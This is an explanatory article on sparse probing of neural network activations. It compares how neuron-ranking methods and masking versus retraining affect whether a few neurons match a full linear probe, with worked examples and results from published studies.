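# Sparse Probing: Whether a Few Neurons Can Match a Full Linear Probe

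## Linear probes, neurons and what it means to match a full probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict one property of an input from a neural network's internal activity, without changing the network. As the network processes a sentence or an image, each layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. The probe uses this vector to predict, for example, whether a word is a verb or a text is in French. The vector may hold hundreds or many thousands of numbers, which the literature calls neurons, and an ordinary probe uses them all. Sparse probing limits the probe to a few neurons to test how many it needs.

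Sometimes a probe seems to need very few neurons. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) concerns probes that use the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, to tell human writing from machine writing. For each of six text generators, training repeatedly selected the same 45 to 62 neurons out of 9,216. A probe confined to those neurons reached 86.5 to 97.2% accuracy, compared with 90.5 to 98.8% for the study's evaluation probe, which was not restricted to them. Interpreting such a result depends on which numbers count as neurons and what the sparse probe is compared with.

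### From a full probe to a sparse one

The usual linear probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a probability:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

P(property present) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. When s is above zero, the probability is above one half and the probe predicts that the property is present. For a property with many possible values, such as part of speech, the probe has a separate set of weights for each value.

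A full probe can use all n neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) defines a k-sparse probe as a linear classifier with at most k nonzero weights. With k = 1, it amounts to a threshold on a single neuron. Trying every combination to find the best k neurons is infeasible, since there are about 2 × 10²² ways to pick 10 neurons out of 768. In practice, researchers rank the neurons by estimated importance and take the top k.

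The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared its classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they take readings without changing it. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum. Alain and Bengio attached probes along the depth of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that the probes' error on unseen images fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical survey, traces the idea itself to two groups who in 2015 trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent individual words.

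### Two things called a neuron

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, carries a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) from layer to layer. Each layer's attention and MLP blocks each compute an update from this vector and add it back. The running sum is called the residual stream, or hidden state. In an MLP block, also called a feed-forward block, one matrix maps the vector to a longer one, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, and a second matrix maps the result back to the original length.

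Some researchers call each coordinate of the hidden state a neuron. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) does so for older, recurrent translation and language models, and *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) does so for a multilingual BERT with 768 coordinates per layer. Others, including Gurnee and colleagues and Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, mean the numbers inside the MLP block just after the nonlinear function. Pythia 6.9B, the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues probed, has 4,096 hidden-state dimensions in each layer but 16,384 MLP neurons, or 524,288 over its 32 layers, so "fifty neurons" is a different fraction of the whole under each definition.

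A neuron may also differ in kind from a coordinate of the residual stream. Every component that reads the residual stream does so through a matrix, so one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices to compensate, and have nearly the same model with entirely different coordinates. The architecture therefore does not favour any coordinate of the stream over a random direction. In the MLP block, the nonlinear function removes this freedom. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating the vector 45 degrees counterclockwise, applying ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The result depends on the choice of coordinates, which researchers call a privileged basis. A feature that has its own neuron can pass through the function without interference from other features.

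Experiments also give some support for this. Gurnee and colleagues trained one-neuron probes to recognise compound words such as "social security", then did the same after mixing the neurons with a random matrix. The best individual neurons predicted better than the best random mixtures. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of components that could account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They needed about 100 times fewer MLP neurons than coordinates of the MLP block's output, and they suspect that the privileged basis is the reason.

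In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report that hidden-state dimensions are not quite arbitrary in practice either, contrary to the theory. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. So a sparse probe on the hidden state can work, as the BERT example suggests, but there is less reason to expect this than for a probe on neurons.

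### Masking and retraining

Suppose someone reports that 200 neurons match a full probe of 2,000. They may have used masking: take the full probe as already trained, set the other 1,800 neurons to zero, and measure its accuracy again. Or they may have used retraining, which means fitting a new probe on the 200 neurons alone. Dalvi and colleagues tried both on part-of-speech tagging, with the hidden-state dimensions of a translation model's encoder. The accuracies for English, in percent, were far apart:

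| Neurons kept | Full probe, the rest masked | New probe, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Top 20% | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5 | 87.2 |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 |

A toy case shows how the gap can arise. Suppose two neurons are exact copies, each 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent, and the full probe computes 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ − 0.6. The probe is always right, because the total is 0.4 for a positive example and −0.6 for a negative one. Masking the second neuron lowers the total for a positive example to 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the probe classifies every example as negative, even though the first neuron still holds all the information. A retrained probe would give that neuron a larger weight and be right every time.

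Masking measures how much the full probe's sum relied on the subset, while retraining measures how well a linear probe can do using only the subset. Retraining is the fairer test of how many neurons a probe needs, and Gurnee and colleagues retrain however they select the neurons.

A neuron can also be said to match something other than a full probe. Wang and colleagues compared the accuracy of single MLP neurons with that of the model itself after prompt tuning, which trains a few artificial input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the best neuron classified 91.6% correctly and the tuned model 91.8%. On one of their seven tasks, the neurons fell well short, at 56.0% against 70.0%. The SST-2 result is striking, but the comparison doesn't include a full probe, which might have done better than both.

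### Accuracy, F1 and AUROC

The studies also differ in how they score probes. For example, suppose a probe for French is tested on ten sentences, two of them in French. It gives the French sentences probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Of the other eight, one gets 0.6 and the rest get 0.3 or less. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe identifies one French sentence, misses the other and wrongly labels one of the other eight as French.

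Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is 8 out of 10. A rule that always answers "not French" has the same accuracy.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives that it finds), or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Both are one half here, so F1 is 0.5. The rule that never answers "French" has an F1 of 0 because it finds no positives.

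AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Here there are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one positive and one negative, and the probe orders 15 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.94. The low F1 came largely from the cut-off. At 0.35, the probe would find both French sentences, still with one false alarm, and F1 would rise to 0.8.

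Dalvi and colleagues report accuracy, Gurnee and colleagues report mainly F1, and studies on detecting false answers tend to use AUROC. Readers can infer little about the loss on one metric from a two-point loss on another.

### What to compare a subset with

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. To judge the score of a probe trained on a subset of neurons, we need three reference points. The full probe shows how much the score drops when the probe is restricted to the subset. A trivial baseline shows what one could score without the network's activations. A random control, which is a probe trained on the same number of randomly drawn neurons, shows how much selecting the neurons helped.

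The share of accuracy retained can make a few neurons look better than they are when a simple baseline already gets most of the accuracy. In Dalvi and colleagues' results, a probe retrained on the top 10% of neurons scores 89.1, which is 95% of the full probe's 93.5. But a lookup table that gives every word its most frequent tag scores 91.6, only 1.9 points below the full probe and slightly above the 91.2 reached with the top 20% of neurons. This doesn't make the neurons useless, because the table is given each word's identity, while the probe has to recover it from activations.

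In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes on MLP neurons to predict when a model would answer a medical question falsely. For BioMistral-7B, the selected neurons reached an AUROC of 0.808, compared with 0.807 for a random control of 500 neurons and 0.769 for the full layer. Choosing the neurons added almost nothing at that size, and the gain over the full layer came from using fewer of them. A smaller probe can evidently outperform the full one. With thousands of weights and a limited number of labelled examples, the full probe can fit accidents of the training data that a smaller probe has less room to fit.

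A random control has to draw its neurons from the same layers as the selected set. Layers differ greatly in how readable a property is, as the ResNet-50 errors show, so almost any neurons from a good layer would seem well chosen next to random neurons from the whole network. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), another study of false answers, therefore draws 250 random sets for each subset size, each with exactly as many neurons from each layer as the selected set. Both sets also need the same type of probe. Antverg and Belinkov found cases in which one type of probe, given neurons in random order, was more accurate than another type given its own best-ranked neurons.

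### Why few neurons would be worth having

Sparse probing is attractive partly because it can localise a property to a handful of neurons. Researchers can then study those neurons one at a time and, if the model uses them, perhaps change its behaviour by changing them.

Another reason to use only a few neurons is to save memory. Alain and Bengio ran into this problem early. Some layers of the image classifier Inception v3 have a few million activations, and a single probe on such a layer took up gigabytes, more than the model itself, so they used a random subset of the activations. In language models, the probe is usually small and the activations take up most of the memory. Storing every MLP neuron of Pythia 6.9B at 16-bit precision takes about a megabyte per token, while storing fifty of them takes 100 bytes. The saving hardly matters for a monitor that reads one layer as the model runs.

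The remaining attraction of a small probe is that it has less room to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorisation by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurs, and training the probe to predict it. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. (This differs from a random control, which randomises the neurons rather than the labels.) A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On a layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. So linear probes memorise less, but they still memorise. When Hewitt and Liang put the linear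 probe's weights through a ten-dimensional bottleneck, real accuracy fell by 0.2 points and control accuracy fell to 64.0%.

Belinkov notes that control tasks best suit properties of single words, but researchers have adapted them to other settings. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies them to hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning, where a probe might score well just by detecting how far along the chain a state lies. To test for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of probes using the real labels was still 0.284 higher on average than that of probes using the shuffled labels.

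Gurnee and colleagues argue that sparse probes have too little capacity to memorise much. This is true of the weights, but choosing the neurons also fits the probe to the labelled data. With half a million candidates and few examples, some neurons will match almost any labels by chance. A sparse probe's score is therefore reliable only when measured on examples that were not used to choose its neurons.

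## How the neurons are ranked and selected

The performance of a k-sparse probe depends on which k neurons it reads, and finding the best k is a hard problem. The number of ways to choose k neurons out of d is

d! / (k! × (d − k)!)

For a single MLP layer of Pythia 6.9B, with d = 16,384, this comes to 134 million pairs and 733 billion triples. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, write the search as an optimisation problem. Among all sets C of at most k neurons, find the one that maximises

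Σᵢ log P(correct label of example i | activations of the neurons in C)

where the sum runs over examples that played no part in training the probe. The sum is high when the probe gives high probability to the right answers. In general this problem is NP-hard: nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

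Taking the top k neurons of a ranking is the usual shortcut. It is fast, but it forces the chosen set of three neurons to include the chosen set of two, and the best sets may not be nested like this. Suppose a property depends on the sum of two quantities, one neuron carries a noisy copy of the sum, and two others each carry one of the quantities exactly. The noisy neuron may be the best single choice, but the best pair is the other two.

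### Sorting the weights of a full probe

Dalvi and colleagues get their ranking from a full probe. They train it to minimise

loss = −Σᵢ log P(correct label of word i) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The first term is the prediction error. The second is the L1 penalty on the absolute size of the weights θ, and the third is the L2 penalty on their squares. Statisticians call the combination an elastic net. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty.

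The L1 and L2 penalties treat correlated neurons differently. Suppose two neurons are exact copies and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is the same however the probe divides the weight, since 1 + 0 = 0.5 + 0.5. The L2 penalty is 1² + 0² = 1 if one neuron gets all the weight but 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if they share it equally, so L2 spreads weight over correlated neurons. The L1 penalty grows at the same rate however small a weight is, so a neuron gets a weight of exactly zero if it doesn't reduce the error enough to offset the penalty. The L2 penalty grows more slowly the closer a weight is to zero, so it makes weights small but rarely exactly zero. Dalvi and colleagues use both penalties because they expect a network to contain some specialised neurons and some groups of correlated ones.

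They set the strengths of the L1 and L2 penalties by trying nine values of each on English part-of-speech tagging. With no penalty, the probe was 94.0% accurate. An L1 penalty of 0.001 alone reduced accuracy to 82.8%, while an L2 penalty of 0.001 alone reduced it only to 93.7%. They chose 0.00001 for both, which gave 93.4%.

The choice of regularization penalty affects the ranking as well as the accuracy. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared rankings of BERT's hidden-state dimensions for parts of speech. The L1 and elastic-net rankings shared up to 64% of their top neurons, but the L2 ranking shared at most 29% with any other ranking. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), which looks for MLP neurons that predict false answers, also reports only weak overlap between the rankings from a sparse and a dense probe.

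Once the probe is trained, Dalvi and colleagues sort the weights for each label by absolute value, since a large negative weight affects the prediction as much as a large positive one. They then keep neurons from the top until these account for a chosen share of the weight mass, the sum of all the absolute weights. Take a probe for nouns with six neurons, a to f:

| Neuron | Absolute weight | Running share of the mass |
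|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 40% |
| b | 3 | 70% |
| c | 1 | 80% |
| d | 1 | 90% |
| e | 0.5 | 95% |
| f | 0.5 | 100% |

The top neuron holds 40% of the mass and the top two hold 70%, so a 50% cut-off keeps two neurons. If all six weights were equal, the same cut-off would keep three. The number of neurons needed to reach a given share measures how concentrated the weights are, but it is a poor measure of accuracy. Neurons with 70% of the mass need not give 70% of the full probe's accuracy, because the small weights may determine the result in close cases or may hardly matter.

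A task such as part-of-speech tagging has many labels, each with its own weights, and Dalvi and colleagues merge them into one ranking as follows:

1. Start with an empty list and a low cut-off, such as 1% of the weight mass.
2. For each label, find the top neurons that reach the cut-off.
3. Add to the end of the list any of these neurons that it doesn't already contain.
4. Raise the cut-off a little and repeat, up to 100%.

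Suppose the task has a second label, verb, with absolute weights of 6 for neuron e, 2 for a, 1 for b, 0.5 each for c and d, and 0 for f. At the lowest cut-offs, a is selected for noun and e for verb. Above 40%, b is added for noun. Above 60%, the second neuron for verb is a, which is already on the list. The final order is a, e, b, c, d, f, with e in second place even though it hardly matters for nouns.

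As written, the procedure lets a label with widely spread weights contribute more neurons than a label with concentrated ones. Antverg and Belinkov, however, report that the original algorithm gave every label the same number of neurons at each stage. If one label had ten important neurons and another had two, the first ten places would go to five neurons from each label, putting three unimportant neurons ahead of five important ones. They replaced the algorithm with a simpler one that ranks neurons by their average absolute weight across all labels, which worked better in early experiments.

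### Why the scale of the activations matters

Sorting neurons by weight can be misleading because a neuron's contribution to the prediction is its weight times its activation, and some neurons have much larger activations than others. A neuron with a weight of 4 may therefore contribute less than one with a weight of 3. If we multiplied every activation of neuron a by ten, a probe could make the same predictions by dividing that neuron's weight by ten, from 4 to 0.4. Neuron a would then drop from first place to last in the ranking for nouns, although it carries the same information as before.

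The penalties make this worse because they discourage large weights, which a neuron with small activations needs to have any effect. The trained probe therefore relies less on such neurons than it would if their activations were larger. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspect that rankings by weight are fragile partly for this reason, since they depend on the variance of the neurons, the correlations between them and the penalty.

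The usual remedy is to standardise each neuron's activations before training by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Each weight then equals the change in the score when the neuron's activation rises by one standard deviation. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) lists this step near the top of its general checklist for choosing variables. Standardising removes the dependence on scale but not the effects of correlation.

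### Scoring each neuron separately

One can also score neurons without training a full probe. The simplest score is the class-mean difference:

sⱼ = | mean of neuron j over positive examples − mean of neuron j over negative examples |

For a property with more than two values, Antverg and Belinkov add up the differences between all pairs of values. They call the method Probeless because it requires only averaging and sorting. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) picks the inputs of its sparse probes the same way, but from learned features rather than neurons.

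The mean difference also depends on the scale of a neuron's activations. Suppose neuron A averages 5.0 on French text and 4.0 on other text, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group, and neuron B averages 0.5 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean difference ranks A first, by 1.0 to 0.4. But A's two groups overlap almost completely, while the means of B's groups are four standard deviations apart. The F-statistic, which divides the variation between the groups by the variation within them, ranks B first.

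A neuron's AUROC, with its activation as the score, does not depend on scale because it uses only the order of the activations. A neuron whose activation is always lower on positive examples than on negative ones has an AUROC of 0. It is as useful as a neuron with an AUROC of 1, since the probe can give it a negative weight, so the ranking should use the distance from 0.5. Guyon and Elisseeff describe this as ranking variables by the performance of a classifier that uses only one. They note that if many variables separate the classes perfectly, scores based on classification success cannot be used to rank those variables against each other.

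Mutual information measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. When the activation x takes a few distinct values, the formula is

I(x; y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of x and label y. For example, suppose half the examples are positive and a neuron is active on 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives. The two combinations in which neuron and label agree each have a probability of 0.4, the other two each have 0.1, and all four would have 0.25 if neuron and label were unrelated. The result is 0.8 × log₂(1.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4) = 0.28 bits. A perfect neuron would score 1 bit and an irrelevant one 0.

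Real activations vary continuously, so researchers have to estimate the probabilities. Gurnee and colleagues estimate them from the distances between neighbouring data points, which is slow. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids the problem by recording only whether each learned feature fires. It picks 1, 20 or 100 features by mutual information, then refits the classifier.

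Mutual information can also detect patterns that the mean difference misses. If a neuron's activation is either very high or very low on positive examples and in the middle on negative ones, the two means may be equal while the mutual information is large. This does not help here, because a linear probe on this neuron has only one threshold and cannot separate the middle from both ends.

### A neuron that is useless alone

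All these scores measure each neuron in isolation. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple example of what this can miss. The paper is about electrodes and brain scans, but the mathematics is the same. In the example, one channel records the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and another records the disturbance alone.

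In a version with neurons, the signal is 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent, and the noise is 0 or 1 with equal chance:

| Property | Noise | Neuron 1 (signal + noise) | Neuron 2 (noise) | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Present | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron 1 averages 1.5 when the property is present and 0.5 when it is absent. An activation of 1 can occur in both cases, so no threshold on neuron 1 is right more than 75% of the time. Neuron 2 averages 0.5 in both cases. It has a mean difference of 0, mutual information of 0 with the label and an AUROC of 0.5, so all three scores rank it at the bottom. Yet a probe that gives neuron 1 a weight of 1 and neuron 2 a weight of −1 subtracts the noise and is right every time.

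Sorting the weights of a full probe would find neuron 2, but it would also suggest that the property is as present there as in neuron 1. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues construct two channels of which only the first differs between the classes, and the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) derives the general rule for this kind of case. If the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the ratio of the weights is

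w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

The second feature's weight grows without limit as its scale shrinks, so scale is again part of the problem. With the numbers that Haufe and colleagues use, standardising both features reverses the order and gives the first about 2.3 times the weight of the second. The second still has a substantial weight, as it should if the goal is to predict well.

Ranking by mean difference finds neurons whose activity changes with the property, while ranking by weight finds neurons that help a particular probe. Weights can therefore mislead someone who wants to know where a network represents French, and mean differences can mislead someone building an accurate detector of French.

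Scoring neurons separately can also select neurons that add nothing to one another. If the best neuron has nine exact copies, all ten get the same score and fill the top ten places, but a probe on all ten does no better than a probe on one. Similar neurons are not always redundant, however. Guyon and Elisseeff consider two variables that are equally good at separating two classes but have independent noise. Averaging them leaves the distance between the classes unchanged and reduces the noise by a factor of √2. Redundancy depends on whether the neurons make the same errors, which separate scores don't measure.

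### Selecting neurons together

L1 selection uses the L1 penalty alone and ranks neurons by their absolute weights, most of which should be zero. Because the probe is trained on all the neurons at once, it can keep neuron 2 in the example above and drop exact copies. The number of neurons it drops depends on λ₁, and many may remain. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained L1 probes to predict false medical answers, between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons kept nonzero weights. Getting a small set requires raising the penalty or keeping only the top k neurons. When several neurons are similar, the one the probe keeps can also change from one training sample to the next.

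Greedy selection builds the set one neuron at a time. It first picks the neuron that predicts best alone, then the one that helps most alongside the first, and so on. In the noise example, it would choose neuron 1 and then neuron 2. The drawback is that it requires training many probes. Choosing the first of BERT's 768 hidden-state dimensions means training 768 probes, and choosing the second means training 767 more. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues put the total for 50 dimensions at around 38,400 probes for a single property.

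Their solution is a probe that needs training only once. For each value v of a property, such as past tense, they fit a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in 768 dimensions, to the activation vectors of the words with that value. It consists of a mean vector μᵥ and a covariance matrix Σᵥ, which records how each pair of dimensions varies together. The probability of v given the activations h then follows from Bayes' rule:

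P(v | h) = P(v) N(h; μᵥ, Σᵥ) / Σᵤ P(u) N(h; μᵤ, Σᵤ)

Here N is the Gaussian density and the sum in the denominator runs over all values u of the property. The probe for dimensions 3 and 17 alone uses entries 3 and 17 of each mean vector and the four entries of each covariance matrix where rows 3 and 17 meet columns 3 and 17. Because this requires no retraining, it is practical to try every candidate at every step. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues fit the Gaussians on one part of the data, choose the dimensions on a second and measure performance on a third, so that a lucky choice of dimensions doesn't inflate the result.

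This speed depends on assuming that neurons can be chosen greedily and that their activations are Gaussian. Greedy search never revisits a choice, so it can miss a pair that works well together if neither neuron is the best first pick. Activations are also often not Gaussian. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show two dimensions of fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, that are informative about singular and plural in Portuguese but are not Gaussian, and their probe did not favour this pair. The probe's boundary between two values can be a parabola or an ellipse rather than a straight line, so it may rank highly some neurons that a linear probe cannot use as well. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) keeps the greedy search but replaces the Gaussian with a probe trained so that one set of parameters works for any subset of neurons.

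Gurnee and colleagues add two methods that use linear probes. One, adaptive thresholding, trains an elastic-net probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest absolute weights, trains a new probe on these, and repeats with ever smaller k. Retraining matters because removing neurons changes the weights of those that remain. Suppose two neurons are copies with weights of 3 each and a third, different neuron has a weight of 4. Sorting once and taking the top neuron selects the third. But if the first cut removes one of the copies, retraining raises the other's weight to about 6, so the next cut removes the third neuron instead. The method also produces a probe for every k along the way.

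Optimal sparse probing searches directly for the best subset of neurons. It trains a support vector machine, a linear classifier that penalises examples on the wrong side of its boundary or too close to it, with at most k nonzero weights. The algorithm repeatedly raises a lower bound on the loss that any subset could achieve. Once it finds a subset whose loss equals the bound, it has proved, without trying every subset, that no other does better.

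The guarantee of optimality is limited in practice. To keep the search feasible, Gurnee and colleagues run the algorithm on only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences, which still allow 537 million sets of eight. They also stop it after 60 seconds, a limit it often reaches when k is large. The proof holds only for the chosen strength of the L2 penalty, which they often had to set high for the algorithm to finish. Optimality also applies only to the training examples, so another subset may do better on new ones.

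### A good ranking or a good probe

Researchers usually judge a ranking by training a probe on its top k neurons and measuring the accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov point out that when each ranking comes with its own probe, accuracy does not show which ranking is better, because a strong probe on badly chosen neurons can outperform a weak probe on well-chosen ones.

To separate the effect of the ranking from that of the probe, they tested seven rankings with both a linear and a Gaussian probe, using up to 150 neurons. Three of the rankings came from the weights of a linear probe, greedy selection with the Gaussian probe, and mean differences. Three more reversed these, putting the supposedly worst neurons first, and the seventh was random. The data covered 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense and gender, in nine languages and three layers of multilingual BERT. Not every language has every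 attribute, so there were 156 configurations in all.

The results fell into three patterns. In almost half of the configurations, every ranking in its normal order beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking. In the second pattern, beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with neurons chosen at random or even from a reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own top neurons. In the third, the linear probe with neurons chosen in either of those ways beat the Gaussian probe with its own top neurons. A researcher who compared only each method's own ranking and probe would have drawn opposite conclusions from the last two patterns, without learning which ranking was better.

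Antverg and Belinkov attribute the second pattern to memorisation. This pattern includes most of the part-of-speech configurations, where a probe can score well by learning the tags of common function words. On control tasks with random labels, the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear one, which fits this explanation. In the third pattern, few or none of the informative dimensions were Gaussian, so the Gaussian probe modelled them badly. Its accuracy sometimes fell as it received more neurons, in some cases below what always guessing the most common value would achieve.

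Comparing rankings is fairer when the probe is the same. The linear probe did significantly better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own at 10 neurons, but better with its own at 50 and 150. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the greedy selection behind the Gaussian ranking is good at finding a few very informative neurons but then misses others, partly because it cannot revisit its choices and partly because it undervalues neurons whose activations are not Gaussian. They conclude that the Gaussian ranking is best for small sets and the linear ranking for large ones. The conclusion about large sets depends on the probe, since the Gaussian probe did better with its own ranking at all three sizes. Ranking by mean differences usually came third, although it did better in a separate test of which neurons the model itself uses.

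Fan and colleagues tested rankings of BERT's hidden-state dimensions using a linear probe with no penalty, on a balanced yes-or-no task for each part of speech. With 30 neurons, the L2 ranking reached 95% accuracy, L1 93%, mean differences 92% and random neurons 81%. With 100, the L2 ranking reached 98% and random neurons 92%. They argue that this kind of test favours rankings that themselves come from linear probes, and that with enough neurons the probe can learn the task from almost any set.

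Fan and colleagues propose judging a ranking by its agreement with other rankings. By this measure, mean differences came first, just ahead of the elastic net, while the L2 ranking came fifth of six and the Gaussian ranking last. But agreement is a doubtful standard. As Fan and colleagues acknowledge, similar methods can raise one another's scores and lower the score of a different method, and the L1 and elastic-net methods are closely related. A ranking may also disagree with the rest because it includes equally good neurons that they missed. Accuracy on unseen data, with one fixed type of probe, is a more direct test of how few neurons a linear probe needs.

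### How much the method matters

Gurnee and colleagues carried out such a test on MLP neurons. They trained a logistic regression on the neurons chosen by each method, for over 100 features and seven Pythia models, and averaged the F1 scores from the best layer for each feature:

| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
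| Class-mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

All the methods do far better than random selection, and the differences between them are small. For a single neuron, the mean difference does as well as any other method, which makes sense because there are no combinations to consider. From three neurons on, the two methods that consider neurons together do better, and with eight neurons the L1 weights lead the mean difference by 1.6 points. Optimal sparse probing ends slightly behind the L1 weights despite its guarantee, probably because of the time limit, the strong penalty and the shortlist of 50.

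Gurnee and colleagues recommend the mean difference when speed matters, adaptive thresholding for trying many values of k, and optimal sparse probing when one needs a proof. They also suggest combining the methods, using a fast score to find promising neurons and layers and then a slower method to refine the choice.

Their own experiments already work this way, which may explain why the methods scored so similarly. Before training any probe, they kept only the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest mean differences, or one in 16 for Pythia 6.9B. A neuron like neuron 2 in the noise example, with a mean difference of zero, would almost certainly be removed before the L1 probe could give it a weight. The comparison therefore shows how well the methods choose among neurons that are already informative on their own, but not how much a joint search of the whole layer would gain. The description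 of the procedure suggests that the random neurons also came from this shortlist. If so, neurons drawn at random from the whole layer would probably have scored lower.

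## The case that a few selected neurons are enough

On this view, most of the neurons that a full probe reads have little to do with the property it predicts. A simple ranking can find the few that matter, and a new probe trained on only those will be about as accurate as the full one. It may even be more accurate when labelled examples are scarce, since it has fewer weights to fit. The main evidence is a 2018 study of translation and language models and a 2022 study of the transformer RoBERTa, both of which came after the discovery of a single neuron that tracked sentiment.

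### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network only to predict the next byte of text in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels for whether a review was favourable or unfavourable. The network has a single layer of 4,096 units, which are hidden-state dimensions rather than MLP neurons. Radford and colleagues then trained ordinary probes on the units' values at the end of each text.

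With few labelled examples, an L1 penalty worked better than an L2 penalty, which suggested that most of the units were irrelevant. Radford and colleagues examined how much each unit contributed and found one that followed sentiment directly. The distribution of its values had two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit correctly classified 92.30% of 25,000 IMDB film reviews. A probe on all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, or 145 more reviews. Radford and colleagues concluded that this one unit held almost all the network's information about sentiment.

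They are unsure why it happened. Knowing whether a review is favourable helps predict its next words, so training on reviews rewards a network for tracking sentiment. The network also has gates that multiply each unit's value separately, which may favour features that line up with single units, for the same reason that the nonlinear function gives MLP neurons a privileged basis.

This remains some of the clearest evidence for the view, because it compares one neuron with a full probe on the same units. But it concerns one property, in a network trained only on reviews, where sentiment matters more than almost anything else. The network did less well on other tasks, and even probes on all 4,096 units had no clear advantage over earlier unsupervised methods at telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

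### A tenth of a translation model

Dalvi and colleagues tested a much wider range of properties. They used a two-layer recurrent translation model, whose encoder has 2,000 hidden-state dimensions, and a similar language model that reads in one direction only. They trained full probes on 20,000 sentences, ranked the neurons by weight mass and kept the top or bottom 10, 15 or 20%. For English parts of speech, the accuracies in percent were:

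| Neurons kept | Translation, masked | Translation, retrained | Language model, masked | Language model, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Top 20% | 84.1 | 91.2 | 72.4 | 89.4 |
| Top 15% | 78.3 | 90.5 | 66.1 | 88.2 |
| Top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 | 54.2 | 85.8 |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5 | 87.2 | 24.7 | 79.2 |
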